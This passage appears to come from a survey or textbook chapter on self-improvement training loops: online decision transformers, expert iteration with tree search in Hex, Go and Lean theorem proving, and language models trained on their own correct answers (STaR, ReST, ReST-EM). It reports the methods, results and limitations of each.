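The loss of influence also does not show that the policy is goal-directed, because Zheng and colleagues varied only the requested return, not the robot or its surroundings. A well-practised habit of hopping would produce the same flat curve.

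### What happens after poor pretraining

The results above start from recordings that contain some competent behaviour. Yan and colleagues also tried data from robots that moved at random, but the online decision transformer learned little from it. Its final scores were 29.08 on the hopper, 14.12 on the walker and 2.15 on the half-cheetah.

They explain the problem with a task that has one decision. The action a is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is (a + 1)² if a is zero or negative and 1 − 2a if it is positive. The best action is 0, with a reward of 1, but the recorded actions are all either near −1, where the reward is almost 0, or between 0.5 and 1, where it is between 0 and −1. The network therefore learns only which actions go with returns near zero or below. When a user requests a return of 1, the data contain no evidence that an action in the middle would produce it. In their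 experiment, the network never found the best action.

The task is easier for an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. From the same data, it can learn that actions of 0.5 are better than actions of 0.9, so it moves towards smaller values, collects new data there and repeats the process. This kind of local improvement requires knowing how the return changes with the action, but the decision transformer learns the inverse relationship. When Yan and colleagues added the gradient of a learned value function, the model found the peak.

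They also give a more general argument, based on a bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved for return-conditioned policies:

requested return − expected return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the chance that a step has an unexpected result, and α is the probability that the policy behind the data achieves the requested return. For a ten-step task with ε = 0.001, the bound on the shortfall is 1.2 points if one recorded attempt in ten achieves the requested return, but about 100 points if only one in a thousand does. Yan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions and with high probability, 1/α grows at least as fast as the square of the requested return when returns are discrete, and at least as fast as the requested return to the power 1.5 when they are continuous.

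The bound does not show, as they conclude, that the actual return must fall as the request moves away from what the data contain. It is tight for the worst tasks, but a larger permitted shortfall does not mean that the shortfall grows in every task. At twice the expert's return, α is zero, so the bound places no limit on the shortfall, yet the loop worked well on the hopper-medium data. The argument does show that the method depends on how the network extrapolates. The highest returns in competent recordings come from behaviour worth strengthening, while those in random recordings may just come from lucky falls.

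Yan and colleagues kept the imitation loss and added gradients from TD3, the value-learning algorithm that served as a comparison for GCSL. Two extra networks estimate the return that follows each action, and the added gradients, with weight 0.1, push the transformer towards actions with higher estimates. After online training, the average score on twelve datasets of walking and running robots was 88.38, compared with 55.14 for the online decision transformer alone. The score rose from 29.08 to 76.13 on the random hopper data, and from about 42, where it had been stuck, to 76.91 on the medium half-cheetah data. On the medium hopper data, the original method did better, scoring 97.84 against 89.07.

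Online training with TD3 gradients and no imitation did almost as well as the combination on the walking and running robots, averaging 87.64. Imitation mattered much more for a simulated hand that opened doors and used tools. On those tasks, TD3 alone averaged 31.85 and often lost skills learned in pretraining, while the combination averaged 87.84. Cloning recent behaviour evidently helped to preserve skills, while the value estimates drove the improvement.

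The maze comparison is less reliable. Yan and colleagues report a score of 15.92 for the online decision transformer on AntMaze-umaze, where Zheng and colleagues had measured 88.5. Yan's group had changed the rewards and other settings, so the lower score may reflect their configuration more than a weakness of the method.

### Online training since 2025

*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) pretrains a decision transformer in the usual way, then drops the imitation loss and finetunes the model with two policy gradient methods, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and the update reinforces those that do better than the group's average.

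Yan and colleagues had tried PPO and found it unstable. Luo and Zhu trace the problem to relabelling. Both methods divide an action's new probability by the probability it had when the policy chose it. Suppose the robot took an action with probability 0.4 when asked for a high return, but would have taken it with probability 0.02 when asked for the lower return it achieved. Relabelling changes the denominator from 0.4 to 0.02, making it 20 times too small. Removing the relabelling made training stable. An imitation loop needs relabelling to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, but relabelling interferes with training once the reward enters the gradient directly.

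In Luo and Zhu's tests with random recordings, the online decision transformer averaged 20.13, the version with TD3 gradients 82.28, and the GRPO and PPO versions about 107. On the maze tasks, the TD3 version did best at 99.53, followed by GRPO at 96.89, while PPO reached only 23.50. The comparison used three runs per method, and the new methods had several to tens of times as many interactions with the environment but far fewer gradient updates. That is a good trade in a simulator, but on a physical robot the extra attempts could outweigh the savings in computing. The main GRPO version must return the robot to an exact earlier state, although Luo and Zhu offer a variant that uses learned values instead.

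In *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL*, Zelezetsky, Kovalev and Panov (2025) leave out the requested return from the start. They first train a simpler network on a task by reinforcement learning while a transformer clones its behaviour. The transformer then takes over and continues learning with TD3. The researchers chose this arrangement because transformers are often unstable when they learn online from the beginning.

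The original loop is still in use. Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues (2026), in *OnDeFog*, adapted it for robots that sometimes lose sensor readings, and they still request twice the optimal return. On recordings with many low-reward attempts, their online system usually matched or beat a version trained only on the recordings. On the medium data it was generally slightly worse, except for the hopper. They suspect that exploration failed to find better trajectories than those already in the buffer, so each new attempt replaced a good example with a worse one. The original procedure allows this because it always discards the oldest trajectory without checking whether the new one is better.

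Conditioning on success has had more influence on large robot models, in a form that avoids impossible requests. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot attempts a task, and people mark the outcome and sometimes step in to correct the robot. A second network learns to predict how far each situation is from success. The system uses these predictions to label each action by whether it improved the robot's prospects enough, and the model then trains on all the data with the label as an extra input. When the robot is put to use, the model is given the label for a good action. The cycle can repeat with new attempts.

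Unlike a request for 7,200 points, a label for "better than expected" normally has matching examples in the data at every stage, and the standard rises as the robot improves. Amin and colleagues chose conditioning over policy gradients partly because their model produces movements through a process whose probabilities are hard to calculate. They preferred it to weighted cloning because weighted cloning would largely discard the poor attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, their full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Because of the human corrections, we can't credit all of this improvement to the model's own successes.

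Such a label works only if the network uses it. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu et al., 2026) found that changing the label had a limited effect on the predicted movement when the label was part of the written prompt. It therefore fed the label directly into every layer of the part of the network that produces actions, and trained the labelling network to predict the label itself instead of a score to be converted into one. In 30 trials per task, a robot stacked bowls successfully 90.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the strongest earlier method, and hung up keys 56.7% of the time, compared with 33.3%. These models learned from fixed recordings that mixed good movements with mistakes, so ignoring the label meant copying both. The hopper could ignore the request and still hop well, because the loop had already removed most of the bad behaviour from the buffer.

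## Expert iteration with search: board games and formal proof

The loops described so far learn from attempts that the policy made on its own, which they can select, weight or relabel but not improve. Expert iteration adds a tree search, which tries possible continuations before choosing a move. A neural network guides the search, the search plays better than the network alone, and the network learns to imitate the search. The improved network then guides the next search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method with the board game Hex, calling the network the apprentice and the search the expert.

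### One round of Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White tries to connect the left edge to the right. On a 9×9 board, one round of expert iteration works as follows:

1. The current network plays games against itself, and the program picks positions from them.
2. In each position, the program runs a search of 10,000 simulated games.
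3. A new network learns to predict what share of the simulations began with each move.
4. The new network guides the searches of the next round.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It then plays random moves to the end of the game, and the program credits the result to every move along the way. The score of move a in position s is

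r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c √(log n(s) / n(s, a)) + 100 × π(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

Here n(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(s, a) is how many of them chose the move, r(s, a) is how many of those ended in a win, and c is a constant. The first term is the move's success rate so far, and the second favours moves the search has rarely tried. The third comes from the network. For a move to which the network gives a probability of 0.5, it starts at 50 and falls to 0.5 after 99 simulations and 0.005 after 9,999. The network's probabilities therefore guide the search at first, but the simulation results can outweigh them later.

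If 6,000 of 10,000 simulations began with one move and 3,500 with another, the network learns to give these moves probabilities of 60% and 35%, their shares of the visits. Anthony and colleagues also tried training a network on the most visited move alone. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games against the other. Visit shares carry more information because they show when two moves are almost equally good, in which case mistaking one for the other does little harm.

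After training on 400,000 positions, the network played about as well as the search it had copied. It won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead. A search guided by the network then won 97% of its games against the plain search. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%, so extra computing does not explain the gain.

The next network imitates this stronger search. Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

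### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind independently developed the same cycle for the game of Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in 2017. Its network has two outputs, the move probabilities p and a value v, which estimates the result of the game. The value estimate replaces the random moves at the end of each simulation. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays both sides, running 1,600 simulations per move. The visit counts N then become the target for imitation:

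π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours the most visited move. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The first term trains the value estimate, the second makes the network imitate the search, and the third discourages large weights.

The result of the game appears only in the first term. The network imitates the search in every position, including the loser's, so this is not filtered cloning. The result affects the policy indirectly, by training the value estimates that direct the search. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that this process improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough, because the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest estimates.

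After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), again without human games. The resulting program, AlphaZero, won 28 games and drew 72 against the leading chess program Stockfish. It won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo.

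The average-data limit does not apply here because, in each position, the network imitates a search that has improved on the network's own first choice. A network that copied this data perfectly would therefore play better than the one that started the round. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on games by human experts. This human-trained network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training.

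Imitation transferred only part of the search's strength to the network. After 40 days, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone had 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the first published AlphaGo, which used search and was rated 3,144.

### What search adds to filtering

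Filtering scores a move by how well the current policy plays after it. In the card game from the first section, this made the winning diamond opening rarer after one round of filtering on random play. A search through all eight possible sequences finds the winning sequence of three diamonds, so a network trained to imitate the search would open with a diamond every time after one round.

Search can also assemble a sequence that the policy would almost never produce in one go, but this advantage depends on being able to judge unfinished work. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model proposes the right next step 10% of the time. It would write a complete correct proof about once in ten billion attempts, so a filter would have nothing to keep. If the search program could recognise each right step, it would need only about ten proposals per step, or 100 in total. If it couldn't, it would have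 to follow up the wrong steps too, and the number of branches would grow back to ten billion.

In board games, search can also get around the support limit. The Hex program tries every legal move at least once, and AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so the search can discover good moves to which the network gave a low probability. This is harder in mathematics, where a step can contain any formula and the search considers only the steps that a model proposes. The support limit still applies to each step, but the model no longer needs a realistic chance of sampling the whole proof.

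The search is goal-directed in the sense defined earlier, because it selects moves based on their effect on the result and selects different moves when the position changes. The network may have learned only which moves such searches tend to select.

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a formal language for mathematics in which a program can check every proof. A proof consists of commands called tactics, which might simplify an expression or apply a known theorem. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or returns what remains to be proved.

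In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) applied expert iteration to a language model that proposed eight tactics for each unfinished goal. Their search examined up to 512 goals per attempt and prioritized those the model predicted had short proofs. After each round, they added the successful steps to a collection of human proofs and retrained the same starting model on the combined data.

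They ran this loop on about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. The share the model could prove rose from 67.8% in the first round to 76.0% in the ninth, and its proofs became shorter on average. On theorems outside the training set, its single-attempt success rate rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The model still failed to prove about a quarter of the training theorems in the ninth round, even though its training data included human proofs of them.

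To test whether retraining contributed more than repeated search, Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. They gave the model 100 proofs of easy inequalities but none for the hardest level. Repeated search with an unchanged model solved none of the 800 problems at that level, while the loop with retraining solved six. Six is a small number, and the result leaves open whether the model gained a new ability or just became more likely to combine steps it already knew.

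### Solve rates over nine rounds

Later provers used many more problems. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes a whole proof at once, without a tree search. The model attempts each statement 16 times, Lean checks the attempts, and one correct proof, if there is one, goes into the training set. Each round then retrains the same base model on all the proofs collected so far, which makes the method filtered cloning with Lean as the filter.

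The table shows how many statements had a proof in each round's training data. Lean Workbook is a fixed collection of 140,000 problems. The other statements are ordinary mathematics problems translated into Lean by machine, and Lin and colleagues added more over time.

| Round | Lean Workbook: solved | Translated problems: total | Translated problems: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,600 (14.7%) | 140,000 | 72,400 (51.7%) |
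| 2 | 23,000 (16.4%) | 270,000 | 128,700 (47.7%) |
| 3 | 24,400 (17.4%) | 270,000 | 161,200 (59.7%) |
| 4 | 25,400 (18.1%) | 882,000 | 425,800 (48.3%) |
| 5 | 27,000 (19.3%) | 882,000 | 436,500 (49.5%) |
| 6 | 27,800 (19.9%) | 882,000 | 443,200 (50.2%) |
| 7 | 28,800 (20.6%) | 1,640,000 | 887,700 (54.1%) |
| 8 | 29,700 (21.2%) | 1,640,000 | 915,700 (55.8%) |
| 9 | 30,300 (21.6%) | 1,640,000 | 928,200 (56.6%) |

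The number of proofs rose most when Lin and colleagues added problems. From round 4 on, another round on the same problems raised the share solved by less than two percentage points. At the end, 78% of the Lean Workbook problems and 43% of the translated problems were still unsolved.

Not all of these failures reflect a lack of mathematical ability, because some of the statements may be false. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024), which describes an earlier prover, reports searching for disproofs as well as proofs, and 17.0% of a version of the same collection was either proved or disproved. The wording of a statement can also affect whether a model proves it. Lin and colleagues translated one problem about an even function in two ways, and their model proved one version in 14 of 16 attempts and the other in none.

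The proofs for round 1 came from another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, so the loop began by imitating that model's successes rather than the prover's own. The finished prover solved 57.6% of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition and school mathematics, within 32 attempts, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL.

Filtering alone can evidently make a prover better than its first teacher. Breaking problems into parts does not always help. When Lin and colleagues had one model sketch a proof and another fill in the gaps, the pair solved 76 of 244 problems, whereas the second model had solved 158 on its own.

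BFS-Prover-V2, which Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, uses a tree search. Each round runs about ten million searches over a collection of three million statements. The training data exclude steps to which the model already assigns a high probability, and also those it gives a very low probability, which are often needlessly complicated.

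Progress still stalled after several rounds, which Xin and colleagues attribute to the model becoming fixed in its style of proof. They then had the current prover solve all the old problems again, kept only the most informative steps, and trained a fresh model on them. The fresh model did worse at first but overtook its predecessor after more rounds.

The largest version solved 86.1% of miniF2F on its own and 95.1% when a general-purpose model divided problems into smaller ones, so part of its final score came from outside the loop. A high score doesn't require tree search, since some provers that write whole proofs scored above 90% that year.

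Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, tried to teach the smaller BFS-Prover-V2 the mathematics of optimisation. Training directly on formalised textbook proofs made it worse. They suggest it learned to produce valid steps in the textbooks' style that did not advance the proof. They therefore had the model prove library theorems itself and trained it on those proofs along with the new material. They also trained it to prefer steps that had led to a proof over valid steps that had not, because Lean's checks don't detect when a valid step is a dead end.

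The best results no longer require this kind of specialised training. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students by using general-purpose models, without fine-tuning, to plan, write and check Lean proofs. Specialised provers can also be narrow. *SorryDB* (2026), which tests provers on gaps in real Lean projects, found that Goedel-Prover did relatively well on benchmark-style problems but worse on other projects, possibly in part because it had learned an older version of Lean.

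### From easy problems to hard ones

Suppose a prover has a one-in-100,000 chance of solving a hard problem per attempt. In 1,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of finding a proof. If training on easier problems raises its chance per attempt to one in 1,000, its chance of finding a proof in 1,000 attempts rises to about 63%. Any proof it finds enters the training data and can help the prover solve still harder problems.

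This works only if there are problems of intermediate difficulty. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a prover that practises on 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, a problem about prime numbers. Once it can prove the 100 theorems, it stops improving, because no small change would let it prove the conjecture.

In board games, self-play provides intermediate levels of difficulty automatically, since the opponent is always about as strong as the player. A theorem's difficulty is fixed, so developers have to supply easier theorems for a weak prover. Polu and colleagues wrote 327 Lean exercises by hand to prepare their model for miniF2F. The model solved only 100 of them, which they took as a sign that the steps in difficulty were too large.

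Newer systems generate problems at the right level of difficulty. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports a finding by the developers of the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) that expert iteration alone soon stalls because successes are too rare. STP's model therefore also proposes new statements that it can only just prove. However, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that these statements tend to cluster around a few topics.

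*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses a similar loop, which generates new theorems from those already proved and discards any that the prover solves too rarely. The remaining theorems all have proofs, so they can serve as training data for the next round. The analysis assumes that training on one round's theorems produces a good enough prover for the next.

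AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, combines both approaches. It trained on about 80 million machine-translated statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). For each of the hardest problems, it also generates millions of variants and learns from them before returning to the original. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

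### Exact tests and cheap attempts

Besides graded problems, the loop needs a reliable test of success. The rules of Go determine who has won, and Lean accepts only valid proofs, so the loop does not learn from attempts that merely look successful. But Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. Lin and colleagues counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, until they learned that one of the formal statements was wrong.

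The loop also needs enormous numbers of attempts. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because each move took only about 0.4 seconds. A tree search must also be able to try a move and take it back, which is easy on a simulated board or in Lean but usually impossible for a physical robot. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of its environment and searches within that model instead.

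Solutions written in ordinary language are easy to generate, but no program can check every step of them the way Lean checks a formal proof. *Lean-STaR* (2024) counts STaR, which trains a language model on its own successful reasoning, as a form of expert iteration. STaR doesn't use tree search, and it checks only the final answer.

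## STaR and ReST: language models trained on their own correct answers

In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on it.

Language models often answer more accurately if they reason in writing first, but paying people to write out the reasoning for thousands of questions is expensive. A few-shot prompt needs only a handful of worked examples, placed in front of each question, but it usually worked less well than fine-tuning a model to give the answer directly. STaR uses a few-shot prompt to produce a full training set.

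### From ten worked examples to a training set

STaR needs a pretrained language model, a large collection of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. One round works as follows:

1. The current model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, with the worked examples as its prompt.
2. The program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the attempt if they match.
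3. For each question the model got wrong, the program shows it the right answer as a hint and has it try again. If the new reasoning ends in the right answer, the program keeps it but deletes the hint.
4. The program fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything it has kept in this round.
5. The new model starts the next round, until accuracy stops rising.

Without step 3, this is repeated filtered behaviour cloning, and Zelikman and colleagues describe it as an approximation to a policy gradient. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The first round had 40 training steps, and each later round had 20% more than the one before, because training slowly at first produced better models in the end.

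In step 1, the model always takes the most probable next token, so it makes one attempt at each question per round. This saves computing but misses many correct answers the model could produce. If its most probable attempt is wrong, the model can fail round after round on a problem it would solve in four out of ten random attempts.

### Problems the model never solves

A failed attempt adds nothing to the training data, so an unsolved problem can become solvable only if practice on other problems helps. In an experiment with addition, GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints, the model had to become good at shorter sums before it made progress on longer ones. The loop stalls when there are no easier problems to learn from first. This is the support limit again, and greedy decoding makes it stricter.

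Step 3, called rationalisation, solves this problem. One example question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The hint marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model has to explain why. It can work backwards from the answer, for instance by writing that the answer should be a place for groceries before the customer pays. The training data then contain the question without the hint, followed by this explanation, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

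Rationalisation is closely related to conditioning a policy on success, with the reasoning as the action. Exact conditioning has the same target as filtering random attempts, so a perfect predictor that had seen the answer would write the same kind of reasoning that filtering keeps, without producing the failures first. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, filtering needs about 1,000 samples to find one example, while a perfect predictor given the answer would need one. Even so, it would only produce reasoning that the model could already generate without seeing the answer.

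A real model with a hint is not a perfect predictor. Ordinary text contains many justifications by writers who already knew the answer, and these do not always show how to find it. A model that imitates them may produce reasoning that would not help without the hint.

Rationalisation worked well on addition. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once.

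*Re-ReST* (2024) trains language agents, which alternate between reasoning and actions. It passes their poor attempts to a second model, along with feedback on what went wrong, and adds the second model's corrected versions to the training data. Like rationalisation, this uses information the agent will not have when it works on a new task.

### Results with GPT-J

After 16 rounds, the model solved 89.5% of sums with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without written reasoning. In another experiment, Zelikman and colleagues introduced longer sums around the 20th round. The model then solved many sums with nine and ten digits, although it had never trained on numbers that long.

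"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" also tests the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot prompt without reasoning | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J, few-shot prompt with reasoning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
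| GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned to answer directly | 73.0% | not reported |

On CommonsenseQA, where humans score 89%, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. Comparing STaR with direct fine-tuning is more informative because both used the same model and the same training set. Direct fine-tuning used every known answer in that set. STaR without rationalisation trained on only 69.7% of the questions and still scored 8.8 points higher, so including written reasoning improved accuracy more than leaving out the other questions reduced it.

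Rationalisation helped much less on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA. It added 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions to the final dataset but only 0.5% of the GSM8K problems, about 71% of which were still missing from the dataset. Giving GPT-J the right answer apparently did little to help it find the calculation.

The loop also needs some initial successes. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the initial model must perform better than chance with a few-shot prompt.

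### Right answers with wrong reasoning

STaR's filter relies on the assumption that reasoning leading to a right answer is better than reasoning leading to a wrong one. This is true on average, but a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, and simple word associations can raise this to about 30%.

Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30 out of 100 questions and guesses on the other 70. It will get 14 of the guesses right, so 14 of the 44 attempts that pass the filter, or 32%, contain bad reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, 35 guesses would pass, and bad reasoning would make up more than half of the training data. Zelikman and colleagues describe filtering out bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem.

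Extra attempts can make this worse. If a model guesses ten times on a question with five options, at least one guess will be right 89% of the time, so most questions it cannot solve will supply a bad example. When Zelikman and colleagues tried more random sampling instead of rationalisation, the models were consistently worse than those trained without either.

The damage was clearest in addition, where the model's written working degenerated into nonsense and progress stalled. Guessing the sum of two five-digit numbers is nearly impossible, but a network can learn to add without writing anything down, as the 76.3% result shows. The filter checks only the answers, so it can't detect when the working deteriorates but the answers remain correct.

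Further rounds are more likely to correct bad reasoning if they use new questions. On new questions, guesses still fail 80% of the time while sound reasoning succeeds, so in the example above the share of sound reasoning would rise from 30% to 68% after one round and 91% after two. On the same questions, the loop may correct nothing, because a model that has learned to give a bad argument for option B on a particular question can repeat the argument and the answer in the next round and pass again. STaR used the same CommonsenseQA questions in every round.

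Zelikman and colleagues found several kinds of faulty reasoning behind correct answers. Sometimes the model wrote that the answer must have the property mentioned in the question, asserted that one option had it, and chose that option without explaining why. At other times its remarks were on topic but did not support the answer.

Training still seems to have improved the reasoning overall. Twenty crowdworkers compared explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the few-shot one than the reverse. They also preferred the trained model's explanations to ones written by people. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to get good explanations from crowdworkers, and do not claim that the model reasoned as well as a human.

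### ReST: raising the threshold for translations

A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) filtered translations by score in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. The scores came from a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgements to rate translations.

ReST has two kinds of step. In a Grow step, the current model translates each sentence in the training set many times, and the reward model scores the translations. ReST adds these to the original human translations, which help keep the model from drifting too far. In an Improve step, ReST discards everything that scores below a threshold and fine-tunes the model on the rest. It then raises the threshold and repeats this step on the same batch. The thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, came from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

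Generating translations takes the most compute, so ReST reuses each batch for several Improve steps. Raising the threshold at each step also keeps the filter useful, because a filter at 0.7 removes almost nothing once nearly all translations score above 0.7. But higher thresholds leave fewer examples, and large models quickly overfit small datasets. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore continued training from the latest model each time and lowered the learning rate.

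On a German-to-English benchmark, the average score on a scale of 100 developed as follows:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 |

Adding the model's own translations without filtering raised the score by only one point, so most of the improvement came from the filtering. A second batch from the improved model then added 5.3 points, but only 0.8 on a set of English-to-Chinese translations. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried more complex reinforcement learning objectives for the Improve step, but plain cloning of the filtered data scored highest.

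Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the model trained only on human translations, but they ranked the versions differently than the reward model did. They rated the version with one Grow step highest, although a second Grow step raised the reward model's scores further. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations become less like those it was trained on.

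ReST's false positives are translations that pass because the reward model overrates them. Raising the threshold can make them a larger share of the translations kept, because a very high score may come from an excellent translation or from a scoring error. When the researchers had a ReST model produce 200 translations per sentence and picked the highest-scoring one, the selected translations reached the maximum score of 1, above the human reference translations. This probably reflects the limits of the reward model as well as the quality of the translations. The researchers propose retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human ratings of the latest output.

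### ReST-EM: many attempts and a yes-or-no test

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted ReST to tasks with a clear test of success. They named their version ReST-EM after expectation-maximisation, the method behind the guarantee for reward-weighted regression. They used MATH, which has 7,500 training problems from mathematics competitions, each with a known answer. They also used the introductory part of APPS, which has 2,342 programming tasks, each with test cases that a correct program must pass.

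In each round, the current model writes 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming task. The method keeps up to ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tunes the base model on them. Human solutions appear only as a few examples in the prompt.

Random sampling lets the model solve many problems that it would miss in a single attempt. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. The limit of ten solutions per problem keeps easy problems from dominating the data. Without it, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time would contribute about 29 solutions, while one that it solves 10% of the time would contribute about three.

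Singh and colleagues left out rationalisation, which in preliminary experiments had substantially increased the number of solutions that reached the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. Random sampling is less risky here than on CommonsenseQA, because competition answers are hard to guess and a random program is unlikely to pass its tests. But a correct final answer still does not guarantee a correct solution, and ReST-EM does not check the steps.

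They tested the method on PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. On MATH, accuracy on new problems rose by 5.9 points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. These results are now of historical interest, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a 500-problem subset of MATH a little over a year later. But the experiments' comparisons of different sources of training data remain useful.

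Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions worked substantially better than fine-tuning on human ones, partly because the model supplied several solutions per problem while the human data had one. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues selected about 5,000 problems that the model had solved at least once and trained on one solution to each. The model's solutions still gave better results.

They suggest this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write. This fits the analysis by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning gives extra weight to examples the model would rarely produce. An unusual phrase in a human solution can therefore strongly affect training even if it is unrelated to the mathematics.

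However, a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the largest model's solutions than from its own, probably because the largest model had solved more of the problems.

### Diminishing returns after a few rounds

Singh and colleagues also tested whether repeating the loop works better than training on one large batch. They generated three times as many solutions per problem with the original model and trained on them once. The resulting model scored 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Data from an improved model seem to have been slightly more useful than extra data from the original one.

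The difference is small, however, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000, which they attributed to random variation between runs. The same variation could partly explain the 1.6-point difference.

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Later rounds added a little on MATH, but on APPS the second round made the model worse on new tasks. Accuracy on the training problems, which the loop was designed to raise, kept rising in both cases, but less and less of the improvement carried over to other problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

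The loop can therefore bring a model close to perfect scores on a fixed set of problems without a matching gain in ability. Developers of theorem provers faced a similar difficulty and responded by adding more problems. For language models too, new problems are much more useful than more attempts at the same ones.

### What restarting from the base model preserves

ReST continues training the latest model in each round, while STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model and carry over only the dataset. If fine-tuning on mathematics damages an unrelated skill, restarting removes that damage from the weights.

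Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming. Results on APPS were similar, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that the model had not trained on. Continued training had evidently made the model more specialised without improving its performance on APPS.

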